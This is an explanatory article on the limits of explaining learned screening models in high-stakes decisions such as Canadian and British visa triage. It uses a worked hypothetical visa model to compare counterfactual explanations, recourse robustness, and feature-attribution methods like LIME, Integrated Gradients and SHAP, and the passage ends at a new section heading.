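# Limits of explaining why a learned model uses particular data in high-stakes decisions

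## What has to be explained when a model screens an applicant

A screening model is a computer program that sorts people's files by how closely they resemble earlier files whose outcome officials already know. Public bodies use such models to sort visa applications, select air passengers for closer inspection and rank files for checking. Usually the model does triage, which means it puts cases into groups that get more or less scrutiny before a person makes the final decision. Many of these models use rules that come from software that searched past cases for patterns, which makes the rules hard to explain. When an applicant asks why the model used a particular fact, such as the city on the application form, there may be no official who chose that fact for a reason. Researchers have developed several techniques for giving an answer anyway. But "why did it use this data?" combines several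 questions, and the value of an answer depends on which one it answers.

### From old files to a flag

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has published more about its models than most. It began using them in 2018 on temporary resident visa applications from China and India, and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

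To build a model of this kind, developers turn each closed file into a training record, a row that holds features and a label. Features are the information the model uses, such as a previous visa refusal. The label is the past outcome it has to predict. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that scans large numbers of reviewed applications to determine how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. The label in that case is an officer's past decision.

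Training is the search for a rule that predicts the label from the features with few mistakes. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing a government peer review, that the Canadian visitor visa model is a decision tree. To build a tree, software looks for the yes/no question that best separates one outcome from the other, splits the records by the answer, and repeats the search within each group. Other kinds of model contain thousands or millions of numbers, which the software adjusts slightly after each wrong guess. People still make choices during this process. Refusals were a small share of the Canadian records, so the builders used under-sampling, leaving out some approvals so that they would not greatly outnumber the refusals.

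The builders also hold back some records and compare the model's predictions with those records' labels. The comparison gives a fair estimate of later performance if the held-back set is large enough and new applicants resemble the old ones. Huang and Grote (2026) stress the second condition in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* because it often fails in practice.

Once in use, the model gives each new file a score, and the system flags any file that scores at or above a threshold the office sets. The threshold depends on how many files the officers have time to check and which mistakes the office would rather make, and no pattern in the data determines it.

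Systems differ greatly in how much they then show the officer. The Canadian model approves the eligibility part of routine applications and leaves the rest to officers, who also screen everyone for security and criminality and make every refusal. Das and colleagues note that officers do not learn the triage rules or receive the model's analysis. By contrast, British officers saw the rating given by a "streaming tool", which the visa service used from 2015. The tool was a tree of yes/no questions that rated each application green, amber or red. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications a day but only 25 red ones. In January and February 2017, Croydon officers issued visas to 96.36% of green applicants, 81.08%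 of amber and 48.59% of red. The inspectors warned of confirmation bias, in which officers look for evidence that agrees with the rating. When the inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers seemed to cite the rating in defence.

So any refusal that follows triage needs two explanations, one for why the model sorted the file as it did and one for why the officer refused it. A refusal letter addresses the second. In a Reddit post collected by Das and colleagues, a traveller with a four-hour layover in Canada received a refusal letter citing insufficient assets. The traveller had declared C$1,500 for the stay, and the friend who posted the story asked whether that was not enough. Nothing in the letter shows whether a model had sorted the file first, or on what grounds.

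### A visa office with 1,000 closed files

A hypothetical visa office has 1,000 past applications and three facts about each applicant: whether an earlier visa application failed, whether the person lives in city C, and whether agent A prepared the papers. Every applicant who lives in city C used agent A, and nobody else did.

| Previous refusal | City C (and agent A) | Past cases | Refused by an officer | Refusal rate |
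|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Yes | No | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| No | Yes | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Model 1 uses two features, previous refusal and city. Its training consists only of counting. Each new applicant's score is the refusal rate of the matching group, and the model flags scores of 50 or more for a closer check by an officer. Run on the old files, it would flag the 50 people in the bottom row, of whom officers had refused 35 and approved 15, but it would not flag the other 180 people officers had refused.

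Applicant X has a previous refusal, lives in city C and used agent A. X scores 70, and Model 1 flags the file.

### Four questions in one

X asks why the model used the city. That could mean any of these:

1. Which inputs moved this score?
2. What change would have altered the decision?
3. Why did training produce this pattern?
4. Is it justified to use the pattern?

If asked which inputs moved the score, the office can answer that the refusal and the city both did. An applicant with neither would have scored 10. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes its output for some cases. Model 1 does not rely on the agent, because changing the agent without changing the city never changes its output. It is harder to divide the 60 extra points between the refusal and the city, and there may be no single right way to do it. The textbook chapter *Explainability* makes the general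 point that several partial explanations of one prediction can all be correct while conveying different information.

Even a perfect account of the score would not show which changes would have altered the decision, because that also depends on the threshold. Without the previous refusal, X would score 40, and with another city, X would score 30. Either change alone would remove the flag. Now suppose the office hires more staff and lowers the threshold to 25. X's score is still 70, and the same inputs moved it by the same amounts, but X would now need both changes to avoid the flag, since 30 and 40 both exceed 25.

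People want to know about such changes for different reasons. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means finding out what to do to get a better decision next time, from contestability, which means having enough information to demand that the office revoke the decision already made. An applicant told "with another city you would have passed" has learnt something about the next attempt, but it is far less clear whether the sentence exposes an error in this decision.

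Neither answer explains why training produced the pattern. The score is 70 because officers refused 35 of the 50 people in X's group. But the officers may have refused those 35 because of forged bank statements from agent A, or because a manager told them to be strict with city C. Both histories yield the same four rows, and therefore the same model, the same score for X and the same list of changes that would have lifted the flag, so probing Model 1 cannot tell them apart. *Explainability* gives a similar example, a points system for predicting whether released prisoners will offend again. Anyone can see that the system changes its points at ages 24 and 40, but finding out why it does so at those ages requires examining the learning algorithm and the data.

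When a person wrote a rule, there is at least someone to ask why. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that automate approvals in immigration cases. Five use only officers' rules, and an official could in principle look up who wanted a given rule and why. The other four combine officers' rules with machine-learned ones. The closest thing the learned rules have to an author is a set of past decisions made by many people.

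Even if an investigator finds that agent A really had been forging documents, it may still be wrong to flag X. X may have used the agent in good faith, and the fraud may have stopped. The office may have a lawful reason to look harder at these files, or it may be burdening a whole city for the conduct of one business. The history of the pattern is only one of the facts that bear on these questions of fairness, purpose and law. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. European guidelines on automated decisions appear to draw the same line. The passage that *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) quotes from them lists the categories of data used and, as a separate item, why the controller considers them pertinent.

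The literature does not use "justification" consistently. *Explainability* defines it as a narrative, composed after the decision, that shows how the decision fits the rules, and the chapter concedes that different justifications can support opposite decisions on the same inputs. Huang and Grote use the term for whether the whole model is fit for use on the whole population of applicants, though they acknowledge opponents who think a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. An office could meet Huang and Grote's definition and still be unable to give X any reasons for the decision in X's case.

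British guidance calls for more than one explanation. The consultation draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), by the data protection regulator (ICO) and the national AI institute (The Alan Turing Institute), uses the example of a hiring model trained on data in which attending an all-male school is associated with later success. It says a rejected candidate should be told why the system reached its result, who is responsible, and whether the treatment was fair, and that an explanation of the data might also help. The draft treats these as different types of explanation, each requiring its own information, and suggests giving the person the most important ones first and keeping the rest easy to access.

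There is a serious argument that we can answer the last question without answering the other three. If a model has predicted well on thousands of cases held back from training, that record supports relying on it whether or not anyone understands how it works. Huang and Grote report this view of reliability and add that fairness and legitimacy need separate justification. The argument has a more specific weakness for a screening model, because a track record only measures how often the model matched the label.

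### What the label leaves out

The label in the table is "an officer refused this application", so it records what officers did. The 1,000 rows don't show whether an applicant would have overstayed, worked illegally or broken some other condition of the visa, and they hardly could for the 215 people whom officers refused, since those people never got the visa. Model 1 would give X a 70 whether all 35 refused applicants in X's group would have overstayed or only two would have. The only safe reading of that score is that officers refused 70% of past applicants with these two features. An explanation that calls X "70% likely to break the rules" makes a claim about conduct that the table doesn't record.

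Huang and Grote describe a general problem in which developers cannot directly measure what they want to predict, so they use an observable stand-in that diverges from it. Their example is health costs, which developers used as a measure of health needs but which may not capture them. For visas, the stand-in has another defect because the people who produce the labels are the same people the model is meant to help.

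Official checks tend to measure how closely a model matches officers' decisions. IRCC says that it reviews its tools to make sure their results are consistent with those of full human review. As a test, it also sends officers a share of the files that the model would approve (*Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). These checks are sensible for that purpose, but if the officers were wrong about a group of applicants, a model that faithfully copied their error would pass.

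A different label can be much closer to an applicant's conduct than a refusal is. Canada's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, in use since 2023, looks for cases in which officers confirmed an attempt to misuse the programme, for instance by establishing that a document was fraudulent. This label still covers only the misuse that somebody looked for and found.

The British streaming tool shows how labels can become less reliable over time. Managers told the inspectors that it ran on data about known immigration abuses, but the Home Office could list a nationality as suspect if it had many "adverse events", and those included refused visa applications, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) recounts. An applicant of a listed nationality automatically got a red rating, officers refused red applications far more often, and the refusals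 then counted as new adverse events. The blog likens this to reinforcement learning, which is probably the wrong name for a tree of yes/no questions, but a simple algorithm can produce the same loop, and Model 1 would. Suppose 50 more people like X apply, and officers who see the flag refuse 40 of them where they would once have refused 35. Retrained on both batches, Model 1 has 75 refusals in 100 cases and gives the next such applicant a 75, even though the applicants have not changed.

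The Croydon figures cannot show how strong this effect was, because a wide gap between green and red would appear both if the tool picked out weak applications and if officers followed the colours. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but withdrew it in August 2020, before a court could rule. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* describes the tool's successor, a "workflow routing solution", as apparently compliant with equality law.

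### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Even the two questions that concern only the model, what moved the score and what would have changed the decision, often go unanswered. People then call the model opaque, a word that covers obstacles with quite different remedies. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates these obstacles, building on a classification by Jenna Burrell.

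The simplest obstacle to an explanation is secrecy, where somebody knows the answer and will not give it. Secrecy can extend to whether a model was used at all. Jagannathan, in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, quotes an immigration lawyer who says that the records applicants can obtain don't simply note whether automated triage played a role, and that there is no formal way to challenge the sorting. More often, institutions conceal how the model works. IRCC says it keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud and protect security. The Home Office admitted in a letter to the challengers' lawyers that nationality was a factor in its streaming tool, but never revealed the weights. According to *New report*, an October 2026 press release from the campaign group Open Rights Group, British officials still routinely cite national security when refusing requests for information about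 AI in the immigration system. There are real reasons for some of this secrecy, since applicants who know the rules can tailor their files to them. But the institution chooses to keep the information secret, and could end the secrecy by disclosing it to the applicant, or in confidence to a court or auditor.

Even if IRCC published its decision tree, with its branching conditions and the details of its under-sampling, most applicants would lack the expertise to use it. The department's impact assessment describes the process as not difficult to interpret, which is no doubt true for its data analysts. But Das and colleagues found applicants piecing together the criteria from one another's bank balances and travel histories. The remedy for this lack of expertise is someone who is trained to read the model and has a duty to tell the applicant what it did.

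Complexity can keep even experts from understanding a model. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when people can inspect it directly and still not understand it. A neural network, for example, may hold millions of numbers that can all be inspected but mean nothing individually. IRCC similarly defines black-box technology as tools whose performance experts can measure but whose logic they do not understand well, and says it does not use them to decide applications. When peer reviewers suggested trying more complex models for visitor visas, the department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain. Not every authority has limited itself to models that people can read. Janneke Gerards reports in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) that the European Court of Justice worried such opacity might make it impossible to understand why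 a program matched a given passenger.

Model 1 has none of this complexity, since it consists of four numbers that a clerk could apply by hand. X may still not know how it works, because the office keeps it secret. Even if the office published the four numbers, X would not learn from them why officers refused so many people from city C.

Selbst and Barocas point out that a model can be easy to read and still rest on a pattern that makes no sense to anyone, a property easily mistaken for complexity. Gerards imagines an algorithm finding that late booking and frequent visits to the airport toilet correlate with terrorism. A border guard could understand that rule immediately and still not know whether to believe it. Selbst and Barocas argue that people normally use intuition to judge whether what a model does is acceptable, and that intuition fails for exactly the odd patterns that make machine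 learning valuable. Intuition can also fail unnoticed when the pattern is familiar. "The model took account of a previous refusal" sounds so reasonable that few people would ask who refused the applicant and why.

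## Changing the inputs to see what alters the decision

The most direct way to find out what a model does with a fact is to change the fact and run the model again. An investigator copies the applicant's file, changes one or more features, submits the copy and records the score, then repeats the process with a different change to the original file. The investigator needs permission to submit files and see the results, but doesn't need to know the code or how the model was trained.

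Applicant X's real file scores 70, against a threshold of 50. Model 1 gives these scores to altered copies of it:

| Change to X's file | Score | Flagged? | Old files with this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | Yes | 50 |
| No previous refusal | 40 | No | 150 |
| Another city, same agent | 30 | No | 0 |
| Another agent, same city | 70 | Yes | 0 |
| Another city and another agent | 30 | No | 200 |

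The scores are direct observations of the model, not estimates, and they confirm that Model 1 relies on the refusal and the city. A theorem shows that simple queries can answer questions on which some popular methods for dividing a score among the inputs do no better than guessing.

The result for the agent is weaker. It shows that the agent makes no difference to X's file, but the agent could still matter for somebody else's. To show that Model 1 never uses the agent, the investigator has to switch it in every combination of refusal and city, which takes eight runs.

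Eight runs take little computing, but real models can have many more inputs. Rotterdam began using a model to flag possible welfare fraud in 2017 and put it on hold in 2021. The model processed 315 inputs, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Even if each input has only one alternative value, changing them one at a time takes 315 runs, two at a time takes 49,455, and three at a time takes more than five million.

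Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals*, give a faster search for monotone models, in which moving a feature in a given direction can only push the decision one way. The number of runs it needs depends mostly on how many features can flip a decision on their own, and hardly at all on the total number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. But learned models often aren't monotone. For example, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine a credit model that favours people with two to four years in their job and marks down those with five or more.

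### Choosing the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation turns the result of such a search into a sentence about the person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The usual definition picks the smallest change that reverses the decision. For a model that flags scores at or above a threshold, it reads:

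$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') < t$$

Here $x$ is the real file, $x'$ is any altered copy, $s$ is the score, $t$ is the threshold and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. The model computes $s$ and the office has set $t$, but somebody has to choose $d$.

If $d$ counts altered features, X has two closest counterfactuals, because removing the refusal and changing the city each take one alteration. Wachter and colleagues suggest a finer measure, which divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (how far a typical case lies from the middle value), so that £1,000 counts for little where incomes vary a lot. This measure fails for X because most of the old applicants had no refusal and lived outside city C, so the median absolute deviation of both features is zero. In such cases, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026)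 uses the standard deviation instead, which is 0.43 for the refusal and 0.40 for the city. Removing the refusal is then a change of 2.3 units and changing the city a change of 2.5. The first is closer only because 250 of the old applicants had a refusal while 200 lived in city C. If $d$ measured effort, changing the city would be closer, since X can move house but cannot undo a refusal.

The office therefore has two true explanations and must choose one. If it writes "without the previous refusal, we would not have flagged you", X never learns that the city also affected the decision. Barocas and colleagues argue that this choice gives the decision maker a new form of power. They also warn that searching for easy changes can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race or something else the person cannot change.

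Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes to each student's data would have produced an average prediction. With a crude distance measure, one answer required an earlier grade average of 8.4, when the students shown had between 2.4 and 3.7. A weighted measure gave sensible answers. For the two black students shown, it raised the exam score and changed their race to white, while for the three white students it changed the exam score but not race. The same network made all five predictions, so a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant, though one that has to change a feature is evidence that the model relies on it.

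The smallest change that alters the decision may not be the one people prefer, either. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases.

### Changes on paper and changes in life

Two rows of X's table describe nobody, since city C and agent A always occur together in the old files. Model 1, like any model, still returns a score for these imaginary people. It gives 30 to the person who lives elsewhere and uses agent A, while an equally accurate model that used the agent instead of the city would give 70, and the old files cannot show which is right. Wachter and colleagues describe the same problem in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classification, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the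 range of real ones. Scores for impossible files accurately describe how the model behaves, but they may have little to do with any applicant.

Some changes to the inputs are possible for other people but not for the person being assessed. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) says that lenders explain refusals by listing the most important features, even when changing those features would not help the customer or when nothing would. It calls these "reasons without recourse" and proposes reporting the probability that a person could get the desired outcome by changing a given feature. X cannot change the previous refusal, so its probability is zero. This score is a good filter for someone planning the next application, but it could be a bad one for someone who wants to contest the present decision, because a feature that nobody can change may be the best ground for complaint.

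Features also change together. The definition holds everything else fixed, but Barocas and colleagues note that a person told to earn more may do it by changing jobs, which resets their length of employment. If the model also uses length of employment, the new application may fail even though the person reached the income target. Someone who stays in the same job and waits for a raise improves both features, and may be approved at an income below the target.

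### The case for leaving the model closed

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves most of the model unexplained, and they think this is an advantage. Even their small network for law students has 941 weights, and large networks have over ten million, so a faithful account of how one works would be useless to most applicants. A counterfactual is short, doesn't expose trade secrets and doesn't require a theory of how the features cause one another. They argue that it can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They would provide counterfactuals after both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those where a human made the final decision, so triage would be covered. European judges have since taken a favourable view of this kind of information.

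The method is most useful when the file contains a mistake. Suppose X has never been refused a visa, but a clerk confused X with somebody else and recorded a refusal. If X is told "Without the previous refusal, we would not have flagged you", X knows which entry to dispute and that correcting it would change the decision.

People may not understand counterfactuals as easily as Wachter and colleagues expected. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value, or counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding of the model compared with no explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people who saw counterfactuals generally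 reported understanding the parts of the interface less well. Neither experiment involved people whose own visa or loan was at stake, and such people might read more carefully.

Barocas and colleagues object that counterfactuals seem helpful only because of unstated assumptions. The method assumes that features correspond to actions and that the training data supply a fair scale, and it ignores the rest of a person's life. For example, advice to stay longer in a job is bad for someone who needs another employer's health insurance. The method also tends to treat outcomes as yes or no, so a borrower may learn how to qualify for a loan without learning that it is expensive. X has a version of this problem, because avoiding the flag does not guarantee a visa. With another city, X would score 30 and avoid the flag, but officers refused 60 of the 200 past applicants in that group.

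One reply is to give people several different counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes themselves, and let them pick what suits them. Another is to ask them first which changes they rule out. These approaches would fix a good deal, including the failure to mention X's city, but they also reveal the model. X's table already contains three of Model 1's four numbers, and a query for an applicant with no refusal who lives elsewhere would return the fourth, 10. An agency that keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud is unlikely to agree to that. Barocas and colleagues ask that decision makers at least disclose how they generate their explanations. This would be easy for an office to do, and X would learn that "without the previous refusal" was one answer among several.

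### When the model changes before the applicant comes back

Following advice takes time, and the office may retrain its model in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the favourable decision whatever the new model outputs. Recent experiments suggest that without such a promise, retraining can easily invalidate the advice.

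Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, covering breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. For every network, they generated counterfactuals for up to 250 cases with an unfavourable prediction. They then tested the same counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of the network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, such as a new random start or a resampled training set. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still produced the favourable prediction 68% of the time on the cancer data, 60% on wine, 59% on diabetes and 52% on credit. Yet the new models differed little from the old ones, and training on resampled records altered only about 5% of predictions. The counterfactuals probably failed so often because the smallest sufficient change stops just past the decision threshold, where a slight shift in the model undoes it.

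Some methods designed for durability did far better. RobX, for example, moves the recommendation towards real cases whose close neighbours also score well, and at least 99.4% of its advice remained valid under every kind of model change on every dataset. On the credit data, though, the changes it recommended were more than twice as large. Formal guarantees were a poor predictor of which advice would last. One method had a guarantee against small shifts in the network's parameters. On the cancer data, 94% of its advice remained valid after such shifts, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start.

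Larger changes are harder for some people than for others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets for *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. They split each dataset into an earlier and a later population, generated durable advice from a model of the earlier one, and checked it against similarly accurate models of the later one. More durable advice steered people more strongly towards parts of the data where favourable labels dominate, which usually means towards the habits of the majority. Gaps between groups in the burden of obtaining a good decision also tended to grow.

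Ganesh and colleagues would rather have the model's owner train several acceptable replacements and deploy the one that keeps the most existing advice valid. If a recommendation has probability $p$ of remaining valid under one randomly drawn replacement, the chance that it remains valid under at least one of $k$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.5$ and three candidates, that is 87.5%. This calculation applies to one person at a time, but an office has to use the same model for everyone, and in the experiments even the best candidate sometimes invalidated part of the advice. Still, the approach makes it look much more practical to promise that advice will remain valid.

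Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model scores applicants higher for activity on the programming site GitHub. Rejected applicants learn this and use tools that generate activity automatically, so activity no longer indicates skill and the next model stops counting it. In a simulation based on real college grades, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% once the model was trained on their new records. It didn't fall when the advice only recommended changes that would improve the grades themselves. König and colleagues had made the superficial change easier so that ordinary counterfactual advice would recommend it, so the 80% fall is an extreme case rather than a typical one.

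The visa office could produce the same effect. Suppose officers refused people like X because of agent A's paperwork, and the office advertises that moving to another city would avoid the flag. Two hundred applicants with a previous refusal move out of city C but keep agent A, and officers still refuse 70% of them, or 140. The group "previous refusal, another city" used to have 60 refusals in 200 cases. When the model is retrained, the group has 200 refusals in 400 cases, so it gets a score of 50 and is flagged. Moving no longer avoids the flag, and people in the group who never lived in city C are now flagged too.

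Advice can stop working even if the model is never retrained. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) ran simulations that kept the model fixed and let applicants' circumstances drift, as incomes do with inflation. The stronger the trend, the less often the advice still worked by the time people had carried it out.

### Why queries cannot reach the origin of a pattern

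The story about the 200 applicants depends on an assumption about why officers refused people like X, and no query to Model 1 can check that assumption. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit by comparing a model to someone who trusts people born under Capricorn. It may be true that this person would not have trusted you if you had been born in another month, but you can't learn from that whether Capricorns are trustworthy or where the belief came from.

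Running every possible file through Model 1 reveals only its four numbers, which are equally consistent with the pattern coming from forged papers or from a strict manager. Each query changes the applicant's file but not the model's training. To test where the pattern came from, an investigator would have to change the old records and retrain the model.

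## Dividing the score among the inputs

Removing X's previous refusal lowers the score by 30 points and changing the city lowers it by 40, but making both changes lowers it by only 60. Model 1 adds 20 points for the refusal, 30 for the city and another 10 for having both. Either change alone removes those last 10 points, so adding the separate effects counts them twice. Anyone who wants to say how much of the score comes from the refusal therefore has to decide how to divide those 10 points between the refusal and the city.

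Feature attribution methods use a fixed rule to give every feature a share of the score. In most of them, the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and a baseline score, which comes from a reference case or a population of cases. The result is a ranked list of features, and people mostly read the top of it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods, and 21 considered the top features the most critical information they relied on.

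### How the shares come about

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The software makes many randomly altered copies of the file, runs them through the model, and fits a formula that adds up one coefficient per feature. Copies close to the real file count for more. In a common version, the coefficients solve:

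$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(s(x') - \beta \cdot x'\right)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

Here $s(x')$ is the model's score for an altered copy $x'$, the average is over copies near the real file, and $\lambda$ penalizes large coefficients.

Model 1 is so small that we can skip the sampling. If every combination of facts counts equally, with no penalty and a constant added to the formula, the best fit is 7.5 points for everyone, plus 25 for a previous refusal and 35 for city C. That gives X 67.5 instead of 70, because a formula that only adds can't reproduce the bonus for having both. If instead a copy's weight halves with each fact changed, the coefficients become 26.7 and 36.7. Nothing in Model 1 determines how fast the weight should fall. For larger models, the coefficients may also change from one run to the next, because each run samples different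 copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies the uncertainty in LIME explanations and warns against overlooking it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the real file $x$, and at each point on the way it measures the gradient, meaning how fast the score changes as one feature moves:

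$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

A decision tree's score stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and there is nothing to add up. To try the method on Model 1, we first have to smooth the model by writing its score as $10 + 20r + 30c + 10rc$ and letting $r$ (refusal) and $c$ (city) vary continuously from 0 to 1. The gradient for the refusal is then $20 + 10c$, which rises from 20 to 30 along the line and averages 25. The gradient for the city rises from 30 to 40 and averages 35. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the method doesn't address how features interact or what logic the network uses. Counterexamples have been found to its claim that only this method satisfies certain axioms (properties that any good method should have). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations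 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since found sets of axioms that only this method satisfies within a class of methods.

The most popular rule is older than machine learning. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. The members join one at a time, each gets credit for what the team gains on their arrival, and the Shapley value is a member's average credit over all possible orders of arrival. With features as the members, it is:

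$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R) \right]$$

$R$ is one order of the $n$ features, $S_i^R$ contains the features that come before feature $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known.

The baseline applicant has no refusal, lives outside city C, and has a score of 10. Adding the refusal first raises the score from 10 to 30, and adding the city then raises it to 70. Adding the city first raises the score to 40, and the refusal then adds the last 30. Averaged over the two orders, the refusal's credit is 25 and the city's is 35, which evenly splits the 10 points that go to whichever input is added second.

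Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and proved that only one solution in a broad class of additive methods has a certain set of desirable properties. That solution is hard to compute because a model with $n$ features has $2^n$ combinations to score. For the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's welfare model, the number of combinations has 95 digits, so software works with a sample of them.

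The proof also assumes a given $v$, which a screening model doesn't provide. Model 1 can score a complete file but not one where the refusal is known and the city isn't, so someone has to decide how to treat an absent feature.

### Five correct answers for X

The table shows X's Shapley values under five such decisions.

| X compared with | Baseline score | Previous refusal | City C | Agent A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
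| An applicant with neither feature | 10 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| An applicant from elsewhere with a refusal | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| An applicant from city C without a refusal | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The 1,000 old cases, absent features filled in independently | 21.5 | 19.5 | 29 | 0 |
| The 1,000 old cases, absent features inferred from known ones | 21.5 | 20.5 | 14 | 14 |

In every row, the shares add up to X's score minus the baseline score. An office that wanted to keep the city out of its letter could compare X with other people from city C, and one that wanted to mention only the city could compare X with other people who had been refused. Both comparisons are sensible for some purposes. For example, a manager in charge of city C might want to know why X scored higher than most other applicants from there.

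The last two rows differ even though they use the same population. The fourth row fills in an absent feature with values from the old cases, regardless of what else is known about X. If only the refusal is known, the filled-in city is somewhere other than C 80% of the time, which gives a score of 30, and C 20% of the time, which gives 70, for an average of 38. If only the city is known, the average is 47.5. The refusal therefore adds 16.5 points when it comes first and 22.5 when it comes second, or 19.5 on average. The same calculation gives 29 for the city. The agent never changes the score, so it gets zero.

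The method in the fifth row infers unknown inputs from known ones. Everyone who used agent A lives in city C, so learning the agent raises the expected score as much as learning the city would. Whichever of the two is added first gets all the credit and the other adds nothing, so each ends up with 14 points. The previous refusal's share rises slightly because it is now more often added after one of them. It replaces the city as the largest share, although the model hasn't changed, and the agent gets 14 points even though Model 1 doesn't use it. Storing city and agent in a single column would return the refusal's share to 19.5 and give the combined column 29.

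Researchers call the fourth row's version interventional and the fifth row's observational or conditional. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent. An explanation that "uses SHAP" could use either version, because Lundberg and Lee defined the method with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, as the most common software also does.

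### True to the model or to the data

The case against the conditional version is that it gives credit to features the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index a share of the credit because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs.

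The objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on people who cannot exist, as some of the queries on X's file do. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features always have the same value, as city and agent do here. In that example, changing the model's output only for impossible cases can change the interventional shares without changing the prediction for any real case.

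Chen and colleagues think that both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested this with a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by share and replaced the top ones, up to ten, with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features near the top that the model hardly used. They also took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. In this test, they found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. A biologist wants to know which genes matter in patients and cares little about which of several related genes a particular model happened to pick.

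X asked why the model used the city, so X needs the interventional version, and Chen and colleagues say most explanations of models do too. "The agent counted 14 points against you" would be a false description of Model 1. The conditional version can still help an investigator because it shows that the city column also carries information about the agent. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect models that depend on a sensitive feature through its proxies, though they acknowledge that checking correlations can also find proxies. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the part of a share that comes from the model from the part that comes from dependencies between features. In X's case, printing both versions side by side would show that the conditional version gives the city 15 fewer points than the interventional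 version and assigns 14 of those points to the agent.

### Same shares, different behaviour

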